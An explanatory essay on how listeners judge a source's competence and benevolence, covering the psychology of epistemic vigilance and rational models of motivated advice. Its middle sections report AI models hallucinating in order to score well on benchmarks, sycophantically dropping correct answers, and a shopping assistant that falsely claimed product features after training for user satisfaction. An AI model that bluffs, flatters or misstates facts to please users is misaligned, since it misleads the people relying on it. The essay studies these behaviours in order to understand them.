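# Judging whether a source knows and whether it means well when it shows no motive

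## What listeners check in an informant

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental processes by which people judge whether to believe what others tell them. The standard account is *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010). People get most of what they know from others, so they constantly risk picking up falsehoods, some accidental and some deliberate. Sperber and colleagues regard deliberate deception as the greater danger.

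Vigilance is compatible with trust, as long as the trust isn't blind. Sperber and colleagues compare vigilance to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also watch where others are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody lurches.

Some psychologists have held that people believe a statement first and check it afterwards. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed people statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about Hopi vocabulary, and followed each with a signal, TRUE or FALSE, sometimes distracting participants during the signal. Distracted participants tended to remember false statements as true, as if the mind accepts whatever it understands and needs extra effort to reject it. Sperber and colleagues answer that participants had no reason to care about Monishnas. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran a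 similar experiment with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people may understand a message and assess it at the same time.

### Competence and benevolence

On this account, a reliable informant is both competent, which means having genuine information on the matter, and benevolent, which means intending to share that information with this audience. "Benevolent" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. A doctor who hides a grim prognosis out of kindness is not benevolent in this sense. A speaker who does not care whether a statement is true also fails the condition, because Sperber and colleagues count "indifference or malevolence" as a failure of benevolence.

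Suppose a woman who takes tablets for high blood pressure asks whether she can add a particular painkiller, and the correct answer is no. Four people might advise her.

| | Means to tell her the truth | Does not mean to |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows** | A pharmacist looks up both drugs and warns her against it | A stallholder who has read the warning says it is fine, to make the sale |
| **Does not know** | A neighbour who has muddled two drugs says it is fine | A party guest who has never looked into it, and likes to sound informed, says it is fine |

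Three of the four give her the same wrong answer, but different evidence would expose each of them. If she asks the neighbour how he knows, she may discover that he is confused. The stallholder could answer any question about the drugs, so only the sale would make her suspect him. The party guest lacks both knowledge and goodwill, though he might be right by luck on another evening.

An informant's knowledge and goodwill both vary with the topic, the audience and the circumstances. Sperber and colleagues give the example of Joan, whom one can generally trust on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging people this finely takes effort, and people often settle for a general impression. Willis and Todorov had participants rate the trustworthiness of faces seen for a tenth of a second. These ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings that others made without a time limit. The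 correlation measures how consistent such impressions are, not whether they are right.

Both checks appear early in life. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before, and they prefer benevolent informants to unkind ones, partly because of what others have told them about a person's character. By four, children can predict that a dishonest informant will say something false. But children and adults are both poor at spotting a lie from the liar's manner, and even trained adults find it hard. Listeners therefore need other evidence to judge benevolence. *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (Kubsch, 2026) lists what they can use: who the speaker is, what the speaker stands to gain, what reputation is at risk, how accurate the speaker has been, and the chain of people who passed the claim along.

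A listener can also check the content of a message, whoever sent it. Some messages are self-refuting, such as a spoken "I am mute". More often, the listener compares the message with beliefs that come to mind while understanding it. If the woman remembers that the leaflet in her tablet box names this painkiller, she has a reason to doubt the advice without considering the adviser. Sperber and colleagues describe three outcomes of such a clash: the listener rejects the message if the source seems unreliable, corrects the old belief if the source has authority and the belief was weak, and has to weigh one against the other if both seemed solid.

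Kubsch points out that checking a claim against what one already believes is only as reliable as those beliefs. A listener with a misconception will accept a false claim that fits it and doubt a true claim that doesn't. When people can't judge a claim for themselves, as is mostly the case when they ask for advice, they fall back on judging the source.

### Language models, hallucination and sycophancy

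A large language model is a program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for each token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on selected examples of instructions and good responses. In preference training, they adjust it towards the kind of answer people prefer, using pairs of answers in which people have marked one as better.

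A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another named an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know.

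Kalai and colleagues trace the problem first to pretraining. A model learns spelling and grammar well because they follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and the text may mention it once or never. They calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least about a fifth of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

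The proof compares producing statements with sorting them. Take a mixture in which half the statements are true ones from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random from a set E of plausible errors. Use the model as a sorter: accept a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors in the set. Each error that the sorter wrongly accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. With the wrongly rejected true statements included as well, the result is:

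error rate of the model ≥ 2 × (error rate of the sorter) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements the sorter accepts and the total probability that the training distribution gives them. Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the text never mentions a person's birthday, the sorter has no way to distinguish the right date from the 364 wrong ones, so it does badly and the model must do badly too.

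Later training reduces hallucination without removing it, and Kalai and colleagues partly blame how developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the argument, compares this to students bluffing in exams.

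Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user regardless of merit. The usual explanation is preference training, commonly done through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the mechanism. If the people who compare answers tend to favour those that agree with the user, the scoring model that developers build from those comparisons will score answers higher simply for agreeing. Training the language model to raise that score then makes it agree more, including with false premises.

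That mechanism may well be real, but it seems to explain less than people have assumed. Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy after each training stage in three open models, using three different tests. Preference training raised it in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the tendency was already there after supervised fine-tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes deferring to a claim in the question from dropping a correct answer when the user objects. Every model tested deferred to such claims straight after pretraining, and a claim attributed to a professor already moved the answer further than one attributed to an unreliable source. Dropping correct answers appeared mainly after the later stages.

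The two studies differ on how models respond to objections. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, even models fresh from pretraining gave up correct answers 59% to 78% of the time. The method may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used a series of escalating rebuttals, some with made-to-order arguments and citations, whereas Yao and colleagues' plainest test was just "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Both teams worked with small models, of roughly three to eight billion parameters. The safest reading is that a model can learn to please its users from the text people write, the examples developers select, or the approval of the people who rate its answers.

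### Four sources with no visible motive

Much of checking a source's benevolence consists of looking for a stake, which is what the source, or someone behind it, gains if the audience believes or acts on the message. Maynard (2026) points out in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that a language model has no commission to earn and no election to win, so it lacks the cue that makes people wary of advertisers and politicians, although the organisations that deploy it may have interests. Kubsch adds that no communicator stakes a reputation on a model's answer.

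A source has no visible motive when its audience cannot see that it has a stake, whether or not it does. Such sources can be people or machines, and there are at least four kinds.

The *honest source that errs* tries to pass on the truth and gets it wrong, as the neighbour did. The competence check ought to catch it, through past mistakes or poor access to the facts, but the benevolence check should reveal no ill will. Some hallucinations resemble this case. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compare what a model states with the probability the same model assigns to it when they query the model separately. If the two agree and the statement is false, they class the hallucination as an honest mistake.

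The *indifferent source* says things regardless of whether they are true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls such talk "bullshit", and the party guest is a human example. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that all language models are indifferent sources because they draw true and false sentences from the same probability distribution and nothing inside them distinguishes the two.

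The results of Liang and colleagues suggest that indifference to the truth comes in degrees. They gave Llama-3-8b, a small and now old model, the role of shopping assistant. They told it that a product had the feature a customer wanted, told it that the product lacked the feature, or gave it no information either way. When the model had no information, it claimed the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before training for user satisfaction and 84.5% afterwards. When the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The model's internal estimates did not deteriorate to the same extent, but its statements followed them less closely.

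Under Sperber and colleagues' definition, the benevolence check should detect an indifferent source, because such a source does not intend to share the truth. (Whether a language model intends or asserts anything is disputed.) The competence check can help only indirectly, when errors accumulate.

The *source that serves a hidden interest* passes on what benefits somebody out of view. Examples would be a patients' leaflet that a drug company has quietly paid for and a shopping chatbot instructed to favour its operator's own brand. Such a source may rightly pass the competence check, since it can be very well informed. For the benevolence check, listeners have to consider the motives of whoever pays or gives the instructions, because the speaker may be perfectly sincere.

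The *source shaped to please* produces what its audience likes because some process has favoured messages that audiences liked, and it gains nothing itself. The clearest case is a sycophantic model, which, unlike a courtier, does not flatter in the hope of a favour. But Yang and colleagues note that developers tend to benefit when a sycophantic model keeps users engaged, so the same chatbot can also serve a hidden interest. A listener checking for benevolence should catch a source shaped to please, because its messages depend on the audience's reaction rather than the truth. But a listener who looks for a gain to the source will see none, and may take its warmth as a sign of good will. A record of past accuracy is also a weak guide unless it includes occasions when the truth was unwelcome, because a source that always agrees with a well-informed person will look well informed.

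So the competence check has to catch the honest source that errs, and catching the other three falls mainly to the benevolence check. Whether the benevolence check catches them depends largely on whether it is triggered by a missing intention to tell the truth or only by signs that the source has something to gain.

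## Why bad motives may have mattered more than honest mistakes

Sperber and colleagues give an evolutionary reason for regarding deception as a greater danger than honest mistakes. They sketch it in two pages and don't try to defend every part.

1. Other people are in general mistaken no more often than the listener is.
2. They know things that the listener does not.
3. So even blind reliance on other people's competence should pay.
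4. Other people's interests overlap with the listener's but rarely match them exactly, and sometimes they do best by misleading.
5. So the main danger comes from dishonesty, and without some vigilance against it listening might stop being worthwhile.
6. Yet people communicate all the time. They must therefore be able to adjust their trust well enough for speakers and listeners both to gain on average.

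Sperber and colleagues conclude that a disposition to be vigilant probably evolved alongside human communication.

### Why blind reliance on competence might pay

The claim about error rates is close to a truism because, as Sperber and colleagues remark, "'we' and 'they' refer to the same people". Everyone sometimes listens and sometimes informs, so informants as a group can't be more error-prone than listeners as a group. This alone makes another person's opinion only as good as one's own. Listeners gain because other people have had the chance to learn things they haven't.

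Suppose a traveller and a villager are each right nine times out of ten about places they know. One of the two paths across the marsh near the village is flooded, and the traveller can only guess which. Taking the villager's word raises the chance of choosing the dry path from 50% to 90%, although the villager is no cleverer than the traveller and the traveller has checked nothing. Whether it would be worth checking the villager's competence as well depends, as Sperber and colleagues say, on how much effort the check takes and how reliable it is.

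Now suppose some villagers earn their living by pulling carts out of the marsh, and always recommend the path they believe to be flooded. Their advice is right only when they are mistaken, one time in ten. If a share *s* of the villagers are like this, a traveller who believes whoever comes along will choose the dry path with probability

0.9 × (1 − *s*) + 0.1 × *s* = 0.9 − 0.8*s*

If one villager in ten is a cart-puller, the traveller is still sent the right way 82% of the time. If half are, asking is no better than guessing. Cart-pullers who know the way are more dangerous than ignorant ones, who would sometimes send people the right way by accident.

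Even among people, the claim about error rates holds only on average, and a particular neighbour may still have muddled two drugs. In *The evolution of testimony*, the philosopher Michaelian (2013) disputes much of the rest of the argument but finds general competence plausible. False beliefs tend to harm the people who hold them, so evolution should have favoured fairly reliable ways of forming beliefs. Michaelian notes that others have challenged this kind of reasoning.

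The claim also assumes that informants and listeners come from the same population, which isn't true of a language model and its users. The model's error rate may be much higher or lower than the user's, and it may be high on one subject and low on another. The case for relying on the model's competence is stronger than in the original argument when the model errs less than a human informant would, but it can fail when the model errs more. Even a well-meaning source is less reliable than a coin toss if it picks the dry path only 40% of the time. The results of OpenAI's o4-mini on SimpleQA show that a widely used source can be that unreliable on some kinds of question.

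Listeners can't work out such a source's error rate by reflecting on their own error rate, so they have to measure it or rely on someone who has. The evolutionary argument treats the competence check as a possible extra, but for these sources it can be the check that listeners most need.

### How much deception there is to guard against

Knowing that people's interests diverge isn't enough to tell how often they lie. Sperber and colleagues describe situations in which a speaker would gain nothing by misleading the listener, such as teaching their own children or coordinating a joint task. They also point out that when a truth and a falsehood would serve a speaker equally well, the truth is usually easier to manage. And a lie that helps the speaker now may damage their reputation later.

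Michaelian distinguishes two versions of the argument. In the stronger one, lies are so common that people who believed everything would be worse off for listening, and communication would die out unless they were vigilant. In the weaker one, people would still benefit from believing everything, but they would benefit more from filtering out some lies. The weaker version can hold with far fewer liars, but it also assumes that the benefit of filtering outweighs the attention it takes and the awkwardness it causes with people who dislike being doubted.

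Michaelian thinks the stronger version fails because lying is too rare. Most people seem to lie infrequently, and a few lie a lot, though Michaelian concedes that the surveys behind this are too limited to settle it. On this view, people stay honest mainly because lying has drawbacks for the liar. Other people may refuse to deal with a known liar, and most people have absorbed norms against lying and feel bad when they break them. Above all, lying is hard work because the liar has to suppress the truth, keep the story coherent, and watch both the listener and his own behaviour.

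Sperber and colleagues also believe that most communication is honest, but they attribute this partly to vigilance, which reduces the occasions when a lie would benefit the liar. This is closer to Michaelian's position than it looks, because a reputation for lying harms the liar only if listeners find out and then withdraw their trust. Michaelian doesn't count this as vigilance, reserving the term for spotting deception as it happens. But a listener who discovers days later that some advice was a lie, and stops asking that adviser, is surely judging benevolence. Even part of the mental effort of lying depends on listeners, since a liar who expected everyone to believe him would have less reason to watch their faces.

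Guilt and the effort of suppressing the truth discourage lying whether or not the listener is alert. If they are the main reasons speakers don't lie, then listeners are protected largely by the way speakers are made. They wouldn't have that protection against a source that feels no guilt and finds falsehood no harder than truth.

### The poor record of human lie detection

The main evidence against effective vigilance comes from experiments in which people watch videotaped statements by strangers and judge which are lies. In a survey of this research that Michaelian relies on, the psychologist Aldert Vrij reports an average accuracy of 54.25%, where guessing would give 50%.

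Liars give little away, and people look for the wrong signs. In a survey across 75 countries, 64% of respondents said that liars look away. Of the 46 studies Vrij reviewed on this, five found that liars looked away more than truth-tellers, six found that they did so less, and 35 found no relationship. Shieber, in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*, cites poor lie-detection results even for customs officials, federal officers and police.

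Even the small margin above chance may have little to do with skill. The communication researcher Timothy Levine compares lie detection to a true-or-false test of 100 questions on which nearly everyone scores about 55. Every student may have learned a tenth of the material, or ten questions may be so easy that everyone gets them right and the other ninety so hard that everyone guesses. Levine thinks lie detection resembles the second case. A few people are transparent liars whom almost anyone can catch, and the rest lie without leaving usable signs. This would explain why scores vary so little between judges. Michaelian concludes that people normally believe what they hear and start checking only when a speaker behaves oddly.

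Sperber and colleagues accept that lies are hard to spot, but argue that researchers should study how people adjust their trust to the situation, the speaker and the topic. Michaelian objects that this assumes vigilance is effective, when lie-detection experiments are evidence against it. The experiments' artificial setting doesn't seem to explain the results either. Michaelian cites work that found people do no better with partners they know well, and Shieber quotes a review that found lies equally detectable whatever the liar's motivation and wherever the conversation took place.

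This evidence is strong, but it concerns only one way of judging benevolence. The usual task removes most of what a listener would normally consider, such as what the speaker stands to gain and whether the speaker's earlier statements proved true. Street (2015) accepts that people perform at about chance, but argues that they make sensible use of context when a speaker's behaviour offers few clues. Mercier (2021), in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, likewise defends listeners against the charge of gullibility, partly because they tend to reject messages that clash with their existing beliefs. The 54% figure is therefore strong evidence against claims to see honesty in a face, but much weaker evidence against judging speakers by their motives and records.

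Shieber also doubts that people judge competence well. In studies by Alexander Todorov and colleagues, people rated the competence of candidates for the US Congress from their faces alone, and the ratings predicted who won. John Antonakis and Olaf Dalgas found that even children's ratings predicted election results with over 70% accuracy, though faces don't reveal intelligence. Shieber concludes that people are vigilant, but mainly about social status. Many social animals also monitor rank, so this kind of vigilance is older than language.

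The election studies suggest that voters let looks influence them even when better information is available. But they don't show that people ignore someone's record after just watching them give right and wrong answers. Developmental psychologists have directly tested whether children do.

### What young children check

Children show vigilance about the message before they start judging the speaker. Sperber and colleagues report that 16-month-olds notice when somebody uses a familiar word for the wrong thing, and that two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false.

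Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, ran three studies with children aged three to five. In the first, the experimenters described one puppet as kind and another as mean, and even three-year-olds preferred to believe the kind one. In the second, they introduced a puppet as a "big liar" who always tells lies. Three-year-olds tended to believe him anyway, but children of four and over worked out that the opposite of what he said was true. In the third, a mean puppet who did not want the child to find a sweet told a lie. Children began to recognise the lie at around four and got better at it over the next two years. So a three-year-old who sides with the kind puppet may not yet understand what a liar does.

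*Retrospective inferences in selective trust* describes the standard experiment on competence. A child first watches two people name familiar objects, one always correctly and the other always wrongly. The two then give different names for an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter records whose name the child accepts. Fabrice Clément, Melissa Koenig and Paul Harris used a version with puppets and children aged three to five. By Michaelian's account, the four- and five-year-olds tended to prefer the puppet that had been right, but trusted their own eyes when even that puppet contradicted what they saw. The three-year-olds showed no clear preference.

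Other experiments have found some preference for accurate informants at age three. In *Children's Selective Trust*, Tong, Wang and Li (2019) collected effect sizes from earlier work. They are given as *d*, which is measured in standard deviations, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For three-year-olds, the median preference for the accurate informant was 0.60 when they chose whom to ask and 0.61 when they chose whom to believe. For four-year-olds, the figures were 0.80 and 0.96.

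Children do more than count mistakes. Corriveau, Kurkul and Arunachalem (2016) propose that they treat accuracy as a sign of wider competence, and cite evidence that children who trust someone to name objects also trust that person to explain the rules of a game. *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption* describes an experiment with one speaker who uttered only tautologies, and so was never wrong but showed no sign of knowing anything, and another who gave real information that the children couldn't verify. By age five, children consistently preferred the second speaker.

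These results fit the idea of two checks, since children respond both to how a speaker treats others and to how accurate the speaker is. But meanness is not the same as lacking benevolence in Sperber and colleagues' narrow sense, and a mean puppet has no obvious reason to misname a toy. A child who avoids the puppet may think it wants to mislead, or may just dislike it.

Michaelian also objects that the experimenters told the children who was mean or a liar, or let them watch someone make obvious mistakes. The children therefore showed that they could use such information, but not that they could detect a liar without it.

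### When niceness and competence conflict

Several teams have made children choose between a source that knows and one that means well. In *When do children trust the expert?*, Landrum, Mills and Johnston (2013) introduced preschoolers to two experts who disagreed, only one of whom had relevant expertise. Five-year-olds sided with the relevant expert more often than three-year-olds did. The researchers then made some experts nice and others mean. Children liked a nice, relevant expert best, but when the relevant expert was mean, they often believed the nice one whose expertise lay elsewhere. According to *The Psychologist*, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the researchers suggested that children may treat niceness as a sign of trustworthiness or competence, or may simply have preferred the nice man.

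Angie Johnston and colleagues (2015) tested 187 children aged three to five with one informant who was competent but mean and another who was incompetent but nice. When the children had to infer competence from the informants' past behaviour, they believed the two equally often. When the experimenters described the informants' competence, the children favoured the competent, mean one. Whom a child believed was linked to how well that child could judge competence, but not to how well they could judge benevolence. These results suggest that children are more likely to believe a nice but incompetent informant when competence is hard to work out, and that they don't always put kindness first.

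Other results are just as mixed. When Bergstra and De Mulder (2018) taught new words to four- to six-year-olds, the children preferred speakers who sounded certain but had no significant preference for nice speakers over nasty ones. Corriveau and colleagues report that past accuracy outweighs an informant's age, familiarity and accent. But Tong and colleagues found that when informants also differed in social characteristics, the median preference for the accurate one vanished (−0.03 for whom children asked and −0.17 for whom they believed). *Trait or testimony* reports that children prefer to learn from people who give positive rather than negative evaluations, however accurate those people have been.

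Neither check outweighs the other in general. Hermes, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) propose that a fast process supplies a default judgement, which a slower, more effortful one sometimes overrides. This would explain much of the variation. A nice manner is easy to notice, whereas judging a record of accuracy takes memory and inference unless somebody sums it up.

How much young children weigh a source's past accuracy also depends on the kind of source. In *Living in a digital ecology* (2025), three- and four-year-olds trusted voice assistants and robots that had been accurate and distrusted those that had not, but they generally trusted humans, even those who had been wrong.

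### What the child studies cannot show about evolution

Three-year-olds' preference for a kind puppet doesn't show that evolution made benevolence the more urgent concern, because by that age children have had time to learn that unkind people are bad company. An ability that appears later could equally well have evolved and needed time to mature. The age at which a preference appears therefore doesn't distinguish learning from evolution, and that age also depends on the task.

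In *Preschoolers, but not yet toddlers, prefer to allocate epistemic trust to leaders*, Margoni, Nava and Surian (2026) tested 445 Italian children, from toddlers to eleven-year-olds, and 32 adults. Participants watched cartoons in which three characters bowed to a leader and gave him their ball, whereas a bully hit them with a stick and took it. The leader and the bully then each pointed to a different strange object and called it a "zaffo". Evolutionary theories of leadership predict that children will prefer from an early age to learn from respected figures, who have more to teach than people who rule by fear.

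Among children who picked one of the two strange objects, 65% of three- and four-year-olds and 84% of nine- and ten-year-olds sided with the leader. But 67% of the toddlers chose the bully's object. That could be chance, since there were only 40 toddlers, and a separate test of where they looked showed no preference. These results don't support an early preference for the leader, but they don't rule out an evolved one that develops later. Culture may also matter. Margoni and colleagues cite earlier work in which Japanese children trusted subordinate characters over dominant ones and Norwegian children made no distinction.

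If deception had been the greater threat, we might also expect children to remember bad people better than ignorant ones. In a dissertation at the University of Minnesota, Hoff introduced preschoolers to people described as smart, not smart, nice or not nice. The children remembered the descriptions of the people who were not nice better than those of the nice ones, but they also remembered the people who were not smart better than the smart ones.

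## How a stake changes the weight of advice

Lie-detection experiments usually leave out what the speaker stands to gain. A listener who knows what the speaker stands to gain can discount the message, or give it less weight, because something other than the truth would explain why the speaker sent it. In *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024) worked out how much an ideal reasoner should discount a message and tested the idea on 77 people. Oktar's team then tested the model on two larger groups, of 626 and 555 people, in *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice*.

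### How the model works

The model starts with what the speaker wants. Suppose the listener is thinking of signing up for a credit card. Call the value of doing so R_L for the listener and R_S for the speaker. The speaker weighs the two together:

joint reward = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

The weight λ represents benevolence on a scale from 0 to 1. A speaker with λ = 1 cares only about the listener's gain, and a speaker with λ = 0 cares only about their own. This definition is closer to the everyday meaning of benevolence than to Sperber and colleagues' narrower one, so the doctor who hides a grim prognosis out of kindness has a high λ.

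Next, the speaker chooses what to say. The speaker imagines a naive listener who takes every statement at face value, and favours statements that would lead this listener to actions with a high joint reward:

P(statement) ∝ exp(β × expected joint reward)

The expected joint reward is an average over the actions the naive listener might take. The number β controls how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding statement. A speaker with a low β often picks a worse one.

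Finally, the real listener uses Bayes' rule to reason backwards from the recommendation to the card's value. For each value the card might have for her, she multiplies the probability she gave it beforehand by the probability that the speaker would recommend the card if it had that value. If she is unsure how benevolent the speaker is, or what the speaker gains, she averages over the possibilities.

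In an invented example, one of two cards, A and B, is worth 1 to the listener and the other is worth 0. She has no idea which is which, but an adviser who knows recommends A. β is 5, and the naive listener always takes the recommended card. The real listener's confidence that A is the better card depends on the adviser's benevolence and on whether the adviser earns a bonus, also worth 1, when she signs up for A.

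| | No bonus | Bonus on card A |
|---|---|---|
| **Mostly selfish adviser (λ = 0.2)** | 73% | 51% |
| **Mostly benevolent adviser (λ = 0.8)** | 98% | 95% |

If A is the better card, recommending it has a joint reward of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1, against 0 for B, so the selfish adviser with a bonus recommends A 99.3% of the time. If B is better, recommending A still has a joint reward of 0.8, against 0.2 for B, so the adviser recommends A 95.3% of the time. The listener therefore learns almost nothing from hearing A recommended, and her confidence that A is better is only 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.953), or 51%.

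Statisticians call this *explaining away*. When either of two independent causes could have produced something, learning that one was present makes the other less likely. In an example from Oktar and colleagues, water on a window suggests rain, but less strongly once you notice that the sprinkler is on, even if somebody turns sprinklers on at random. A recommendation likewise suggests that the card is good, but less strongly once the listener hears about the bonus, because the bonus is another reason why the adviser might have recommended it. The bonus doesn't make the card any worse, and the listener needn't suppose that the adviser profits at her expense. If the adviser is benevolent, the bonus is a weak reason, so it explains little away.

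A stake can also change the meaning of what a speaker leaves out. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes a similar model, in which the speaker wants the listener to reach a particular conclusion but also prefers to say true things. Such a speaker would use strong evidence if there were any. If a stallholder who badly wants to sell a painkiller can only say that some customers seem to like it, the listener can infer that there is no stronger evidence, and can end up less convinced than if the stallholder had said nothing.

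### Testing the model on people

Each of the 626 participants in the first large experiment considered advice about credit cards, houses or prescriptions. In the credit-card version, someone who has "done a lot of research" urges the participant to get a card called DoubleCash. The adviser is a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, and receives a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. For each of the 16 combinations, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that the card was a much better choice for them than other cards. They also rated how much each adviser cared about them and how much each bonus would matter to the adviser, and the researchers used these ratings in the model.

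Participants believed benevolent advisers more and well-paid advisers less, and a bonus reduced belief less when the adviser seemed benevolent. Across the 16 combinations, average ratings correlated with the model's predictions at 0.96 for credit cards, 0.94 for houses and 0.99 for prescriptions. For individual participants, the mean correlation was 0.60.

Correlations this high don't show that people reason the way the model describes. The researchers also tried a much simpler rule, which subtracts the adviser's gain from the adviser's benevolence (λ − R_S). It explained 31.9% of the variation in the ratings, and the full model explained 31.7%. The simple rule also scored better on a standard measure of fit that penalises each adjustable parameter. The full model did better only at predicting how much a given increase in the bonus would lower belief in different advisers.

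The second experiment could distinguish the simple rule from the full model. Under the simple rule, a bigger payment to the adviser is always a reason for doubt, while in the full model that depends on whether what is good for the adviser tends to be good for the listener. The researchers rewrote the three scenarios so that the adviser and the listener tended to benefit together. The card company now split the referral bonus equally between adviser and customer. Houses with a high commission were urgent sales at a steep discount. Drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients.

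With these shared payoffs, larger payments to the adviser raised participants' ratings. The full model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.96 in all three scenarios, whereas the simple rule's correlations were negative (−0.59, −0.21 and −0.49). A rule that added the adviser's gain instead of subtracting it would have done well here but failed in the first experiment. The researchers acknowledge that people might switch between two simple rules depending on the situation. The 555 participants had read an explanation of how the payoffs were linked, and the researchers had excluded another 83 who didn't understand it. People may be less discerning when they have to work out for themselves whose interests coincide.

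The researchers describe this result as incentives increasing trust, but the higher ratings need not mean that participants trusted the adviser more. Half of a $1,000 bonus makes a card more attractive whoever recommends it. A high commission was a sign of a discount on the house, and a payment for past success is evidence of a doctor's skill. The model's own equation for shared payoffs includes this effect. It sets the probability that an option is good for the listener, before anyone recommends it, at

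(1 − ρ) × 0.5 + ρ × (the adviser's gain)

where the gain runs from 0 to 1 and ρ is the strength of the link, also from 0 to 1 when the interests coincide. If ρ is 0.6 and the adviser's gain is 1, the listener is already 80% confident before the adviser has spoken. The experiment does show that people don't treat every payment as grounds for suspicion. What matters to them is whether the payment would pull the adviser away from what is good for them.

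### Whether language models weigh motives

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave the scenarios with independent payoffs to language models. They asked each model to rate the advisers, the payments and the recommended options, and checked whether its ratings fitted together as the rational model predicts. For four leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.91. Their ratings of the options also correlated with people's at 0.92 or more. Three models trained to reason at length before answering did worse, at 0.33 to 0.72.

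The correlations with the rational model were much weaker for real advertising. Wu and colleagues took transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three language models about the product, the channel's trustworthiness and the value of the deal to the channel. Their answers had correlations with the rational model of between −0.01 and 0.19. Adding a sentence that told the models to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the correlations, but to no more than 0.31. These low correlations don't prove that the models were gullible, because they may have been responding to other information in the transcripts that the rational model ignores, some of it perhaps relevant to the channel's competence.

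Newer models have a related weakness. They can recognise harmful advice and fabricated evidence, but often fail to apply that judgement when they act on advice or compare sources. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 4.8, on tasks such as avoiding online scams. An adviser with a concealed malicious aim cut their success rate by about 41 percentage points on average, even though the same models rated harmful suggestions as worse than helpful ones when asked. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that six models reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation, but endorsed sources that used them when several sources disagreed.

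### Adding what the source knows

In the rational model, speakers differ in what they want but not in what they know. Every speaker already knows R_L, the value of the card to the listener, and in the credit-card scenario even the stranger has done the research. In the simulations by Oktar and colleagues, a listener is willing to believe any speaker who gains nothing from the recommended action. That listener would therefore be willing to believe the neighbour who muddled two drugs, since he has no stake and means to help. The parameter β allows for some wrong recommendations, but the researchers fitted a single value for all advisers, so it can't distinguish a confused adviser from a well-informed one. Wu and colleagues say that a full test of vigilance needs a model that combines competence and motive.

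Philosophers had already built models of how far to believe a source that may be unreliable, for whatever reason. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) explain the two main ones in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*. In Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann's model, a reliable source reports the truth, and an unreliable one in effect answers at random. The listener doesn't know which kind she is dealing with, so each message changes her opinion of both the source and the claim.

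Suppose a listener thinks a claim is only 10% likely and gives the source an even chance of being reliable, and the source then asserts the claim. A reliable source would assert it only if it were true, so the probability that the source is reliable and makes the assertion is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An unreliable source would assert it half the time whether or not it were true, so the corresponding probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The probability that the source is reliable therefore drops from 50% to 0.05 / 0.30, or about 17%. Her belief in the claim still rises from 10% to 25%, because the source might be reliable. If she had thought the claim 50% likely at first, her opinion of the source would not have changed.

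Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere's model allows for many degrees of reliability, including sources that are wrong more often than right. A listener who thinks she has met such a source should take its word as evidence for the opposite, as the traveller should if he knows he is talking to a cart-puller. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn used large-scale computer simulations to test how accurate listeners are when they follow each of the two models.

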